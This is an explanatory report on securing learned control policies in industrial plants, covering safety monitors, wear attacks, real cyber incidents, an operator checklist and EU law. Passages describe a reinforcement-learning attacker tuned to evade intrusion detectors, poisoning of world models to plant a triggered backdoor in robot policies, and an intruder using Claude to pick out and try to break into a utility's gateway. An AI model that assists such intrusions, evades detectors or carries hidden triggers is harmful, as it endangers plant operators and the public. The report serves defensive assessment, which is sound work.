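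Suppose the proposal is 0.9 from the starting point, and the two nearest directions have limits of 0.5 and 0.6 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The permitted distance is 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.15 = 0.675, which is three quarters of 0.9. The monitor keeps the proposal's direction but reduces each setting's change from the starting point by a quarter. It also sends the policy a penalty that grows with the distance removed.

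In one class of cycles at one load, the monitor replaced 88.5% of the policy's commands early in training, 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000 cycles. Training settled after about 50,000 cycles, or roughly two hours including pauses.

The team then compared the finished policy with a neural-network controller trained on the 68,000 mapping cycles.

| | Learned policy | Reference controller |
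|---|---|---|
| Typical load error (root mean square) | 0.137 bar | 0.107 bar |
| Cycles above the pressure-rise limit | 19 | 330 |
| Average excess, per degree | 0.61 bar | 1.18 bar |
| Thermal efficiency | 30.2% | 28.8% |

The load error of 0.1374 bar is small against targets of a few bar, though the reference controller tracked the load slightly better. The reference controller had no way to keep within the pressure limit, so producing fewer violations than it did is not a demanding test. The 19 remaining violations matter more to an operator than that comparison. They were fairly small, and the team had set the limits conservatively, but the monitor reduces the number of dangerous cycles without eliminating them.

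### What the monitor would do against an attacker

Bedei's team designed the monitor to guard against an inexperienced policy rather than an attacker, but its position in the system also helps security. The policy ran on a Raspberry Pi and sent its commands over a network link to the computer that drove the engine, which also ran the monitor. The monitor would therefore still check the commands if an attacker replaced the policy or changed its commands on the link. It also served as the fallback in the rare cycles when the Pi responded too late.

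The monitor's weak point is its sensors. It selects its limits using measurements from the previous cycle, so a false reading of the combustion timing could make it apply the wrong ones. A separate check that used a different sensor would reduce this risk.

In a second experiment, the team retrained the policy to get half of the fuel energy from ethanol. The monitor had no map for this region, so the team switched it off and relied on slow changes and less random exploration. Violations in the test runs fell from 159 at the start to 64 and then 4, while the load error grew from 0.139 to 0.237 bar.

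The starting figure is odd, because the same policy had produced only 19 violations in its earlier test. The missing monitor or a different load pattern may explain the difference. Bedei and colleagues say that switching the monitor off was feasible only because the policy had already learned safe behaviour with the monitor on. Their argument applies to a policy that changes slowly through legitimate updates, but an attacker who overwrites the policy file can change all of its behaviour in one cycle.

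### How many safe runs are enough

A protection that has never failed in testing can still fail in use. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Its system changes network addresses in a water treatment plant so that an intruder cannot map the network. A badly timed change could delay commands and upset the process, so a learned model of the plant predicts the physical effect of each change, and a shield blocks any change predicted to push tank levels or acidity outside the alarm limits.

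The team recorded no violation in 50 runs but did not claim a violation rate of zero. If each run has a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in 50 runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This chance is 5% when p = 5.8%, so the test is still compatible with a violation in about one run in 17. To lower this upper limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 runs without a violation.

The count also depends on how the team defined a violation, which was a reading outside its limits in two consecutive one-second samples. That definition suits a slow water tank, but an HCCI engine would complete a dozen cycles in one second, and a single cycle could break it.

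The calculation also treats the runs as random samples of normal operation. An attacker looks for the conditions in which the shield fails, so the rate under attack could be far higher than 5.8%.

### Wear inside every permitted limit

Most limits apply to a single command or reading. Wear builds up over thousands of commands, so a controller can shorten a machine's life without exceeding any limit.

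A rule that allows one change every two hours permits twelve changes a day, or six starts. If a chiller normally starts each morning and stops each night, a misled policy could start it six times as often without breaking the rule. The hotel's limits on valve movement have the same weakness, because a policy could still move the valve back and forth by ten points dozens of times a day.

A daily or monthly cap on starts would catch this better than a minimum interval between starts alone. An engine controller could similarly keep a running total of steep pressure rises, including those just under the limit. The cap has to leave room for unusual weather or heavy use, and an attacker can use up that room, but it still limits the damage.

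The wear might go unnoticed for years. A valve that fails after seven years instead of ten looks like an ordinary bad valve, especially to an owner who has only a few. Maintenance records from similar sites would give a better chance of spotting the wear.

### Reinforcement learning as the attacker's tool

*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) studied deliberate wear at a small liquid-mixing plant. Unlike in the rest of this subject, the attacker used deep reinforcement learning, while an ordinary programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that follows fixed logic, ran the plant. The attacker did not steal a policy. The "AI-protected" part was a set of neural networks for detecting intruders.

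The testbed had two supply tanks, a mixing tank, a pump and valves, with the same kinds of industrial controllers and network equipment as real plants. The attacker was connected to the network between the PLC and the field equipment and delayed messages without changing their content. The delays made valves act at the wrong moment, which caused extra valve movements and less accurate mixtures.

One learned policy, the scheduler, chose when to interfere and for how long. A second, the disturber, chose which messages to delay. Both learned from the reward

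R = α · D + β · (1 − C)

where D measures the disturbance to the process and C how detectable the action is. The team chose α = 0.55 and β = 0.45 after trying several combinations. They trained both policies in simulation and then tested them on the physical plant.

With the chosen weights, the attack put valves and other actuators through 7.9% more cycles and cut output by 4.1%. The slow, cautious version of the attack put the process 3% off its setpoints on average, compared with 9% for an aggressive version.

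Pasikhani and colleagues counted cycles but did not run any part to failure. If a valve lasts for a fixed number of cycles, cycling it 7.9% more often shortens its life by 7.3%, so a valve due to last ten years would fail nearly nine months early. Such early failures would be a real cost across a large plant, but hardly large-scale sabotage. A manager would probably notice the 4.1% drop in output long before anyone noticed the valve wear.

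How well the attack stayed hidden depended on what the attacker knew about the detectors. The detectors caught 84% to 99% of attacks that used random delays. They still caught about 70% of cautious attacks by an attacker who knew nothing about the detectors, although roughly half of their alarms were false. When the attacker knew exactly what the detectors measured, the detectors caught 0.1% of attacks or less.

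The 7.9% figure comes from a tuning test in which the detectors missed 88% of the attack, so it may overstate what an attacker without inside knowledge could do undetected. The study left out detectors based on physical rules, such as a maximum delay between a valve command and the resulting flow. The team suggests such rules as a cheap defence, and they would be a sensible first choice because an attacker cannot produce the extra wear without disturbing that timing.

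Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to work best in batch processes such as blending and dosing, where normal variation hides small delays. A delay of milliseconds would not affect a chiller controller that acts every five minutes. It could matter a lot in a robot's motion control, but it would also be easy to notice there.

### Attacks on real plants

The best documented case of damage to a cooling system happened at an Israeli food producer. In May 2026 an intruder entered the company's network and reached the controllers of two refrigeration systems, according to Profero, the security company that handled the response. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports Profero's account.

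On the older system, the intruder changed setpoints, protection thresholds and alarm limits. Engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the intruder also wiped the controller's configuration and manually forced valves open. Three compressors broke. Relief valves released the refrigerant as designed, but they were not meant to protect the compressors. The intruder had also changed the login, locking out the people who could have intervened.

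Several protections failed together here because they were all settings on the same controllers. The intruder needed only access and a knowledge of refrigeration, not malware on the controllers or a learned policy. Profero attributes the attack to a group it describes as directed by the Iranian state.

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes coordinated attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 against more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The team judged that the attackers' aim was purely destructive.

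A smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, came under attack on the same day. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the intruder had spent about a week exploring its network. The intruder then stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the intruder was still in the network. The outage was short, and the staff's work kept customers from losing heat or power. In the terms used above, this was stopped service. Without those backups, a stopped turbine in December could have left 50,000 people cold even though no machinery was broken.

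Other cases also caused no lasting damage to machinery. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a malicious program that interfered with power equipment in Kyiv, caused a blackout of several hours but no lasting damage, according to *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Cooling Post's *Keeping systems safe from cyber attacks* reports that ransomware disrupted building services at a health facility in Winnipeg.

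Operators cannot always trust their screens during an attack. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a campaign against US government, water and energy sites in which intruders falsified the values on operators' screens. A person relying on such a screen is no longer an independent safeguard, but a pressure gauge fitted to a pipe and not connected to the network would still show the real pressure.

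Published accounts of the Israeli and Polish attacks describe ordinary logins and configuration tools, and mention no stolen learned policy. They also show why an attack involving a learned policy could go unnoticed. The Polish plant's staff at first blamed the shutdown on a contractor's mistake, and resetting the controllers erased their logs. An investigator would have even less reason to suspect an attack if a policy had been manipulated into wearing out a compressor over several months.

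### Knowing how to break a machine

Help Net Security's article summarises about forty incidents that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, ransomware and similar attacks on computers, and only a handful reached machinery. The article argues that whether an attack caused damage depended mainly on whether the attacker understood the equipment. One malicious program aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a coding error, and its developers had not finished the function meant to change the process.

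A saboteur who stole a copy of BCOOLER would learn how the controller responds to each reading, but not what a compressor can survive, because BCOOLER learned to save energy within limits that engineers had given it. The saboteur would learn more from the HCCI policy, since its training penalised steep pressure rises and its behaviour partly reflects where they begin. The monitor's map of safe limits would be more useful still, and it deserves at least as much protection as the policy.

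Attackers might also use machine learning to model a plant from its logs. CSET expects this to make skilled groups' attacks fail less often but not to help less skilled groups much. It also warns that a model trained on a plant's data could produce false sensor readings that make the plant adjust itself until it damages its equipment or products.

Language models might change that assessment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder attacked the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, looking for data to steal. Claude, the model the intruder was using, identified an industrial gateway on the network as a valuable target. The intruder then had Claude try to break in by guessing passwords, but this failed. Dragos, an industrial security company, found no evidence that the intruder saw anything behind the gateway.

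Recognising a gateway is useful, but it is far from knowing which command will ruin a pump. The case therefore doesn't fully support Help Net Security's view that AI is supplying the missing plant knowledge.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that current models can carry out increasingly complex chains of attack without human help, and that this ability is advancing quickly. Its finding concerns cyber attacks in general. Breaking a plant's machinery is a separate skill from getting into its network, and testing that skill would require a realistic model of the machinery, its interlocks and the people who can switch it off.

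## What an operator should assess before deployment

An operator can do most of this assessment while the policy runs in a simulator or in shadow mode, before it controls any equipment. The questions in the table cover who can reach the policy, what it could do to the plant, and where it came from. If an answer matches the last column, the policy should stay disconnected from the equipment until someone fixes the problem.

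| Question | Evidence to demand | Test | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can query the policy, how fast, and through which interface? | List of accounts, interfaces and limits | Query a test copy as fast as it will answer | There is no limit, or outside queries can reach the live loop |
| Who holds the file? | List of every copy and everyone who can read or replace it | Offer a test controller an altered file | The controller loads it |
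| What would a copy be worth elsewhere? | Contract terms and number of sites that share the policy | Run the policy in a simulator of another site | The operator must pay for leaks it cannot prevent |
| What do inputs and logs disclose? | Sample of everything that leaves the site | Ask an outsider what a week of it reveals | It reveals something the operator must keep secret |
| What is the worst permitted command? | List of limits and where each one runs | Search a simulator for the most harmful permitted commands | Someone could be hurt, or staff could not respond in time |
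| Are the interlocks independent? | Drawing of each interlock's sensor, wiring and login | Falsify the policy's reading and check the interlock | The interlock fails, or one login can change both |
| Can the plant return to ordinary control? | Written procedure that names who decides | Disconnect the policy without warning the shift | Staff need the vendor's help or permission |
| Where did the training data, simulator and updates come from? | Record of the sources behind each version | Compare old and new versions, then restore the old one | The vendor cannot trace a version, or the operator cannot refuse it |

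An operator with little time should first assess the most harmful command the policy is permitted to issue. If that command would only leave some offices too warm, mistakes in the other checks would lead to financial loss or leaked secrets. If it could injure someone, the policy is unfit to use, however strictly queries are limited.

The closest official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the US and six other countries. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary. The American Hospital Association (2025) recommends it to hospitals for systems such as energy control, heating and cooling.

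### A campus with a hosted policy

Suppose a vendor offers to control an office campus's chilled-water plant and expects to save the campus $90,000 a year on electricity. Every five minutes, a gateway computer in the plant room sends 50 readings to the vendor's servers. A policy running on those servers returns water temperature targets and on/off commands for two chillers and their pumps. The vendor also runs a web page where customers' engineers can enter hypothetical conditions and see what the policy would do.

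This campus is fictional, but its controller resembles BCOOLER in its inputs, its commands and how often it acts. The limits suggested below are judgements, not published standards.

### 288 queries a day

The live loop needs one query every five minutes, or 288 a day. The web page uses the same policy but has no limit on how fast someone can query it. At 100 queries a second, an attacker could send 5 million queries, enough to copy one of the simulated robot policies, in about 14 hours. If the vendor capped the campus at 2,880 queries a day, ten times its normal needs, sending 5 million would take about 4.8 years.

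The cap works only if the vendor counts states rather than web requests, because a single request might carry a thousand states. It also has to apply to the combined queries of every account that can reach the same policy. Otherwise, an attacker with 100 accounts could still send 5 million queries in 17 days. The live control loop needs a separate allowance so that no one can use up the day's queries on the web page and leave the plant without commands.

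Even a well-designed query cap leaves several attacks open. It does not protect against a stolen file. Someone who records the live loop gets 288 pairs of states and actions a day without sending any queries. If the web page refuses impossible values, an attacker could find the input limits with about 2,000 queries, which would take less than a day under the cap. An attacker who already knows the usual range of each sensor may need far fewer than 5 million queries to make a copy. An attacker who can alter the plant's readings could use the 2,592 spare queries a day to check which false readings would mislead the policy.

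The cap also works only for slow plants. An engine controller can process 5 million queries in less than five days of normal running, so a cap of ten times the normal rate would be useless.

For the campus, the simplest solution is to remove the web page or connect it to a model that gives approximate answers. If the vendor wants to give random answers to implausible queries, it should do so only on this page, never in the live loop. The gateway should have its own credentials, which the web page doesn't accept.

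To test the query cap, an engineer with an ordinary account can send 10,000 queries to a test copy. The service should stop answering after 2,880, and somebody at the vendor should notice. CISA recommends keeping access logs for AI services and giving the AI system its own identity in them, so that an investigator can tell its activity from that of a person or another machine. Somebody also needs to review the logs, because recording excess queries does not stop them.

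### Copies of the file

The vendor's list of copies of the policy should include backups, copies on contractors' laptops and the small files used alongside the neural network, such as those holding the averages and spreads that rescale the sensor readings. If the gateway also stores the policy so that it can keep saving energy when the internet connection fails, the service is more reliable, but anyone with a key to the plant room could steal the policy.

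On this campus, the old rules can run the plant during an outage, and the savings lost without the policy, about $250 a day, are a poor reason to keep another copy of the file. An engine or a fast robot, however, needs its policy on or near the machine because the policy must respond within milliseconds.

To stop an intruder from replacing the policy file, the vendor should digitally sign each version, and the system that runs the policy should check the signature before loading the file. An engineer can test this by changing one character in a copy and trying to load it on a test controller, which should reject the file and raise an alarm. A valid signature proves that the file was signed with the vendor's key and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the policy works well, and an intruder who has the key can sign any file, so the operator should ask who holds the key.

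### What a copy would earn elsewhere

The campus would lose very little if a competitor copied its controller, but the vendor could lose a lot. If 40 sites each pay $30,000 a year for policies that began as the same network, a copy puts $1.2 million of annual income at risk. The operator should therefore read the contract closely. A vendor might reasonably ask the campus to protect its own passwords, but the campus should not accept liability for a leak from the vendor's servers.

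The vendor can estimate the value of a stolen copy of the campus policy by running the policy, without retraining, in a simulator of another site. If it performs well there, it is worth stealing for resale, and the vendor should pay for stronger protection. A watermark might help to trace a stolen copy.

If the policy performs poorly at other sites, resale is less of a worry, but a copy would be just as useful to an attacker targeting this campus. The operator should therefore never use resale value to decide how well to protect the plant.

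### A week of outgoing data

A year of logs from the live loop would hold 105,120 pairs of states and commands, twelve times as many examples as were needed to copy the household battery policy. An operator who caps queries but emails these logs to a contractor still gives away data that could be used to copy the controller's policy. CSET recommends guarding the *data historian*, the database of a plant's past readings.

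CISA distinguishes engineering documents, such as network diagrams, equipment lists and safety logic, which stay useful to an attacker for a long time, from temperatures, pressures and flows, which lose their value sooner. These readings can still reveal what an organisation is doing, and a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form. CISA therefore advises operators to agree in writing how a vendor may use, store and move their data, and whether the vendor may train models on it. The campus's contract should also cover what happens after the service ends to any policy trained on its readings.

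For the test, the operator gives a week of outgoing messages, including error messages and transmission times, to someone who does not know the site. That person tries to work out what the sensors measure, when the buildings are empty and how busy they are. The operator should write down beforehand which facts must stay secret, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. Everyone expects offices to be empty at weekends, but revealing that a hotel room is empty or when a factory operates might matter a great deal.

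If the outsider learns too much, the operator can remove sensor names, send fewer readings or shorten how long the vendor keeps them. Computing on encrypted readings could hide them from the vendor, but current methods are too limited for a policy like this one.

CISA also prefers that a plant push data out of its network rather than give an AI system standing access to it. The campus gateway can follow this advice by opening every connection itself and receiving the policy's command in the reply, so that nobody outside can start a connection to the plant. But the plant still acts on the reply, so an intruder on the vendor's servers could choose the temperature targets. A device that physically lets data travel only outwards would close that route, but it would also rule out hosted control because no command could come back.

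### The worst permitted afternoon

An operator should work out what would happen if the policy issued the most harmful command its limits allow at the worst possible time. This assessment is the same whether the command results from a copied policy, a false reading, a software fault or an intruder at the vendor.

Random testing is a poor way to find that command. David Eklund, who studies learned robot controllers at the Swedish research institute RISE, says some bad behaviour occurs only in situations that are very hard to find by hand or by random testing. His group searches for them with an optimisation program. A mathematical proof that the controller stays within its limits would be better, but it takes a lot of computing.

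The campus can apply the same idea to its limits by training a second policy in the simulator to do as much damage as the limits permit. Suppose this training shows that the limits allow a policy to switch off both chillers on a hot afternoon. If the campus has the same water loop and 1-megawatt heat load as the earlier example, staff have 35 minutes before the water is 5°C too warm. If the on-call technician needs 45 minutes to get there, the plant fails the test. CISA recommends starting with simple tests, then using realistic equipment outside production, and only then testing on the working plant.

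A fixed rule could keep one chiller running in hot weather. If that chiller removes 600 kilowatts, only 400 kilowatts are left to warm the water, and the same rise takes about 87 minutes. The rule must also control the chiller's pump and temperature target, because a running chiller with a high target may cool the water very little. Another rule could limit each chiller to four starts a day to reduce wear.

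These rules have to run on the campus's own building management system. If they ran on the vendor's servers, an intruder there could delete them and change the policy at the same time.

The same 5°C could have quite different consequences in a hospital or a large data centre. If warm water for an hour would endanger patients, the operator needs a separate cooling supply or a policy that only advises. CISA suggests limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can grow before staff notice them. A person could reasonably approve each chiller shutdown, which happens a few times a day, but someone who had to approve all 288 commands would soon do so out of habit.

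### Separate sensors, wires and logins

A chiller needs a steady flow of water through it. If the pump stops while the compressor runs, the water inside can freeze and burst the tubes. A flow switch normally prevents this by stopping the chiller.

Suppose the drawing shows that the campus chillers have no flow switch wired to them and instead receive the flow reading from the building management system, over the same network as the gateway. Anyone who could falsify that reading could stop the pump and keep the compressor running, so the plant fails this test too. A switch in the pipe, wired straight into the chiller's stop circuit, would solve the problem without any software.

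An engineer can test the repair safely with the compressor's power isolated. The engineer makes the network report a normal flow, stops the pump and checks that the stop circuit opens. The engineer then unplugs the network and repeats the test.

The operator should also log in with the gateway's account and try to change an alarm limit or a protection threshold, which the system should reject. The intruder at the Israeli food producer could change such settings. A vendor may want one login for everything because it makes support easier, but the operator should decline, since anyone who obtained that login could change these settings too.

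### Going back to the old rules

CISA recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI. On the campus, the old rules might take over after two missing commands in a row, or when the water has been more than 3°F from its target for 15 minutes. Only a person should be able to switch control back to the policy. If the plant switched back automatically, an attacker could cause repeated handovers, each of which might start or stop a chiller.

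The operator on shift should be able to turn the policy off without first calling a manager or the vendor. Only about $250 a day is at stake, so the operator has no reason to hesitate. A vendor that earns a share of the savings loses money whenever the policy is off, so the contract should rule out any penalty for switching it off.

An operator should test the fallback to the old rules by disconnecting the gateway on a mild day, without warning the shift but with an engineer standing by. The engineer measures how long the old rules take to gain control and checks whether any machine starts or stops unnecessarily. The test should last longer than the two hours of data that BCOOLER's team discarded after each handover.

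One successful test is not enough. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The old rules can also go out of date. If a technician replaces a pump and updates only the policy, the rules may fail when the plant needs them. The campus could repeat the test after every major equipment change and twice a year, once with the night shift.

### Training data that look safe

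A policy can pass every test of normal operation and still contain behaviour that somebody planted during training. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen through a supplier of training data.

Some robot developers now use a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. It can generate artificial training data or replace a simulator. In the study, the attacker supplies recordings of robots at work. The recordings look safe, and a policy trained directly on them would be good. But small changes to the images make the world model predict the wrong outcomes, and a policy trained on those predictions learns a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular object is in the robot's view.

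The team demonstrated the whole chain, from altered images to a compromised policy, in one simple simulated task. With 5% of the starting scenes altered, the policies usually performed as well as clean ones, but tended to choose the attacker's action when the object was in view. With a larger world model trained on real robot data, they showed only that alterations could distort its predictions. In a separate test, they made a model generate videos of dangerous actions, such as putting a bomb in a gift box, but these were not good enough to train a policy.

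Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified the attacks in more realistic training systems. They also gave the attacker full knowledge of the world model, a strong assumption but plausible when developers use public models. The existing filters they tried were unreliable or did not work.

None of this involved a chiller. A plant's simulator is usually built from the plant's own logs, so an attacker would have to alter those logs or get into the vendor's systems. But the campus policy began as a network trained on data from 40 sites, and the campus operator knows nothing about security at the other 39.

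The vendor should keep a record for each version that lists the data, the simulator, the starting network and the person who approved the release. CISA also recommends asking the vendor for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and for a promise to tell customers if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice.

Before accepting an update, the campus can run a year of recorded states through the old and new versions of the controller and look at the largest differences between their commands, since an average could hide one terrible command among the year's 105,120. This comparison catches ordinary mistakes and crude tampering, but it would probably miss a backdoor, which changes the controller's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears, because the recorded states are unlikely to include that trigger. The fixed limits on the building management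 system protect better against backdoors. After the comparison, the operator should also test that the old version can be restored.

Daily retraining makes this review harder because nobody will carefully examine 365 versions a year. The campus could accept small changes automatically and hold back any version whose commands differ by more than a set amount, but an attacker could then make many small changes. Comparing each version with one from several months earlier, as well as with yesterday's, would help reveal slow drift. Monthly updates would be easier to check but might save slightly less energy.

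### What the guidance and standards leave out

Besides CISA's guidance, three sets of standards and three EU laws are relevant. NIST SP 800-82 is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to securing operational technology, and its third revision was published in 2023. IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. ISO 10218 covers the safety of industrial robots, and its 2025 edition includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. The EU laws are the Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act.

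| Text | Risks it addresses | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | Data leaks, vendor access, poor testing, missing fallback | Query limits and copying through replies |
| NIST SP 800-82 | Intrusion, stolen files, slow recovery | What a policy's replies disclose |
| IEC 62443 | Weak network separation, excessive access, insecure products | The worst command a permitted user can send |
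| ISO 10218 | Injury by industrial robots | Policy theft, leaked readings and all other machines |
| Machinery Regulation | Dangerous machines, including through corrupted software | Policy theft, leaked readings and wasted energy |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security flaws in connected products | Local settings, interlocks and fallback |
| AI Act | Poisoned data, misleading inputs and loss of confidentiality in high-risk systems | All of these in systems that are not high-risk |

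IEC 62443 is probably the most useful of these for arranging the campus network. Operators using it divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the connections between zones, called conduits. The gateway would go in one zone and the chiller controllers in another, with only the permitted temperature targets and on/off commands passing between them. But even a secure conduit would let through a harmful command within the permitted range.

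CISA comes closer to addressing the risks of learned policies and refers security teams to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. But it does not discuss copying a policy from its replies to queries, and it gives no figure for a query limit. It also notes that international technical standards for AI are mostly better suited to office computing than to industrial plants.

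### EU law as it stands in October 2026

The Machinery Regulation will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Compliance & Risks' *New EU Machinery Regulation Faces Implications of Emerging Technologies and Digital Transformation* describes its requirements on protection against corruption, faults in control systems and controllers whose behaviour evolves. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour, according to a European Parliament summary. A learned system that stops a robot when a person approaches might be such a component, but an ordinary energy-saving policy is not.

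The European Union's regulation on machines applies mainly to manufacturers, but operators can ask for the instructions it requires. These must describe the risks that remain despite the machine's protections and what to do after a breakdown. An operator should compare both with the commands the learned policy is allowed to give. Someone whose changes to a machine create a new hazard can also take on the manufacturer's duties, so a campus that plans to connect a learned controller to an old chiller should first check whether this would apply.

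The AI Act comes closest to addressing the theft and manipulation of policies. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. But these rules will probably not apply to most energy-saving policies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, provides that a system used only for purposes such as performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

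The worst command that the controller is permitted to issue therefore matters for legal as well as engineering reasons. If that command could only make an office campus too warm, the system would very likely fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. A hospital could not assume the same, although a safety component is high-risk only if it also belongs to one of the products or sectors that the Act lists.

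The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed sectors, which include critical infrastructure (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and on 2 August 2028 for listed products. A system already in service on the relevant date generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The wording is unclear on whether daily retraining counts as such a change.

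The amendment removed most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in machinery, and the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP stresses that the general safety requirements still apply in the meantime. For more than eighteen months, a manufacturer may therefore have no detailed AI rules to follow when showing that a learned safety function is safe, although it can use suitable standards from the AI Act once they exist.

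The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to another device or a network (McCann FitzGerald, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The campus gateway would almost certainly qualify. The vendor's hosted policy may count as part of the same product if the gateway cannot function without it.

Most of that law applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline, but its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this duty also covers older products, even ones the manufacturer no longer supports.

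Someone can copy a policy through permitted queries without exploiting a software flaw, so the vendor might not have to report the copying. The campus should therefore write a reporting duty into the contract. It could require the vendor to tell the campus within a day if anyone exceeds the query cap, reads the policy file without permission or installs a version that the campus has not accepted.
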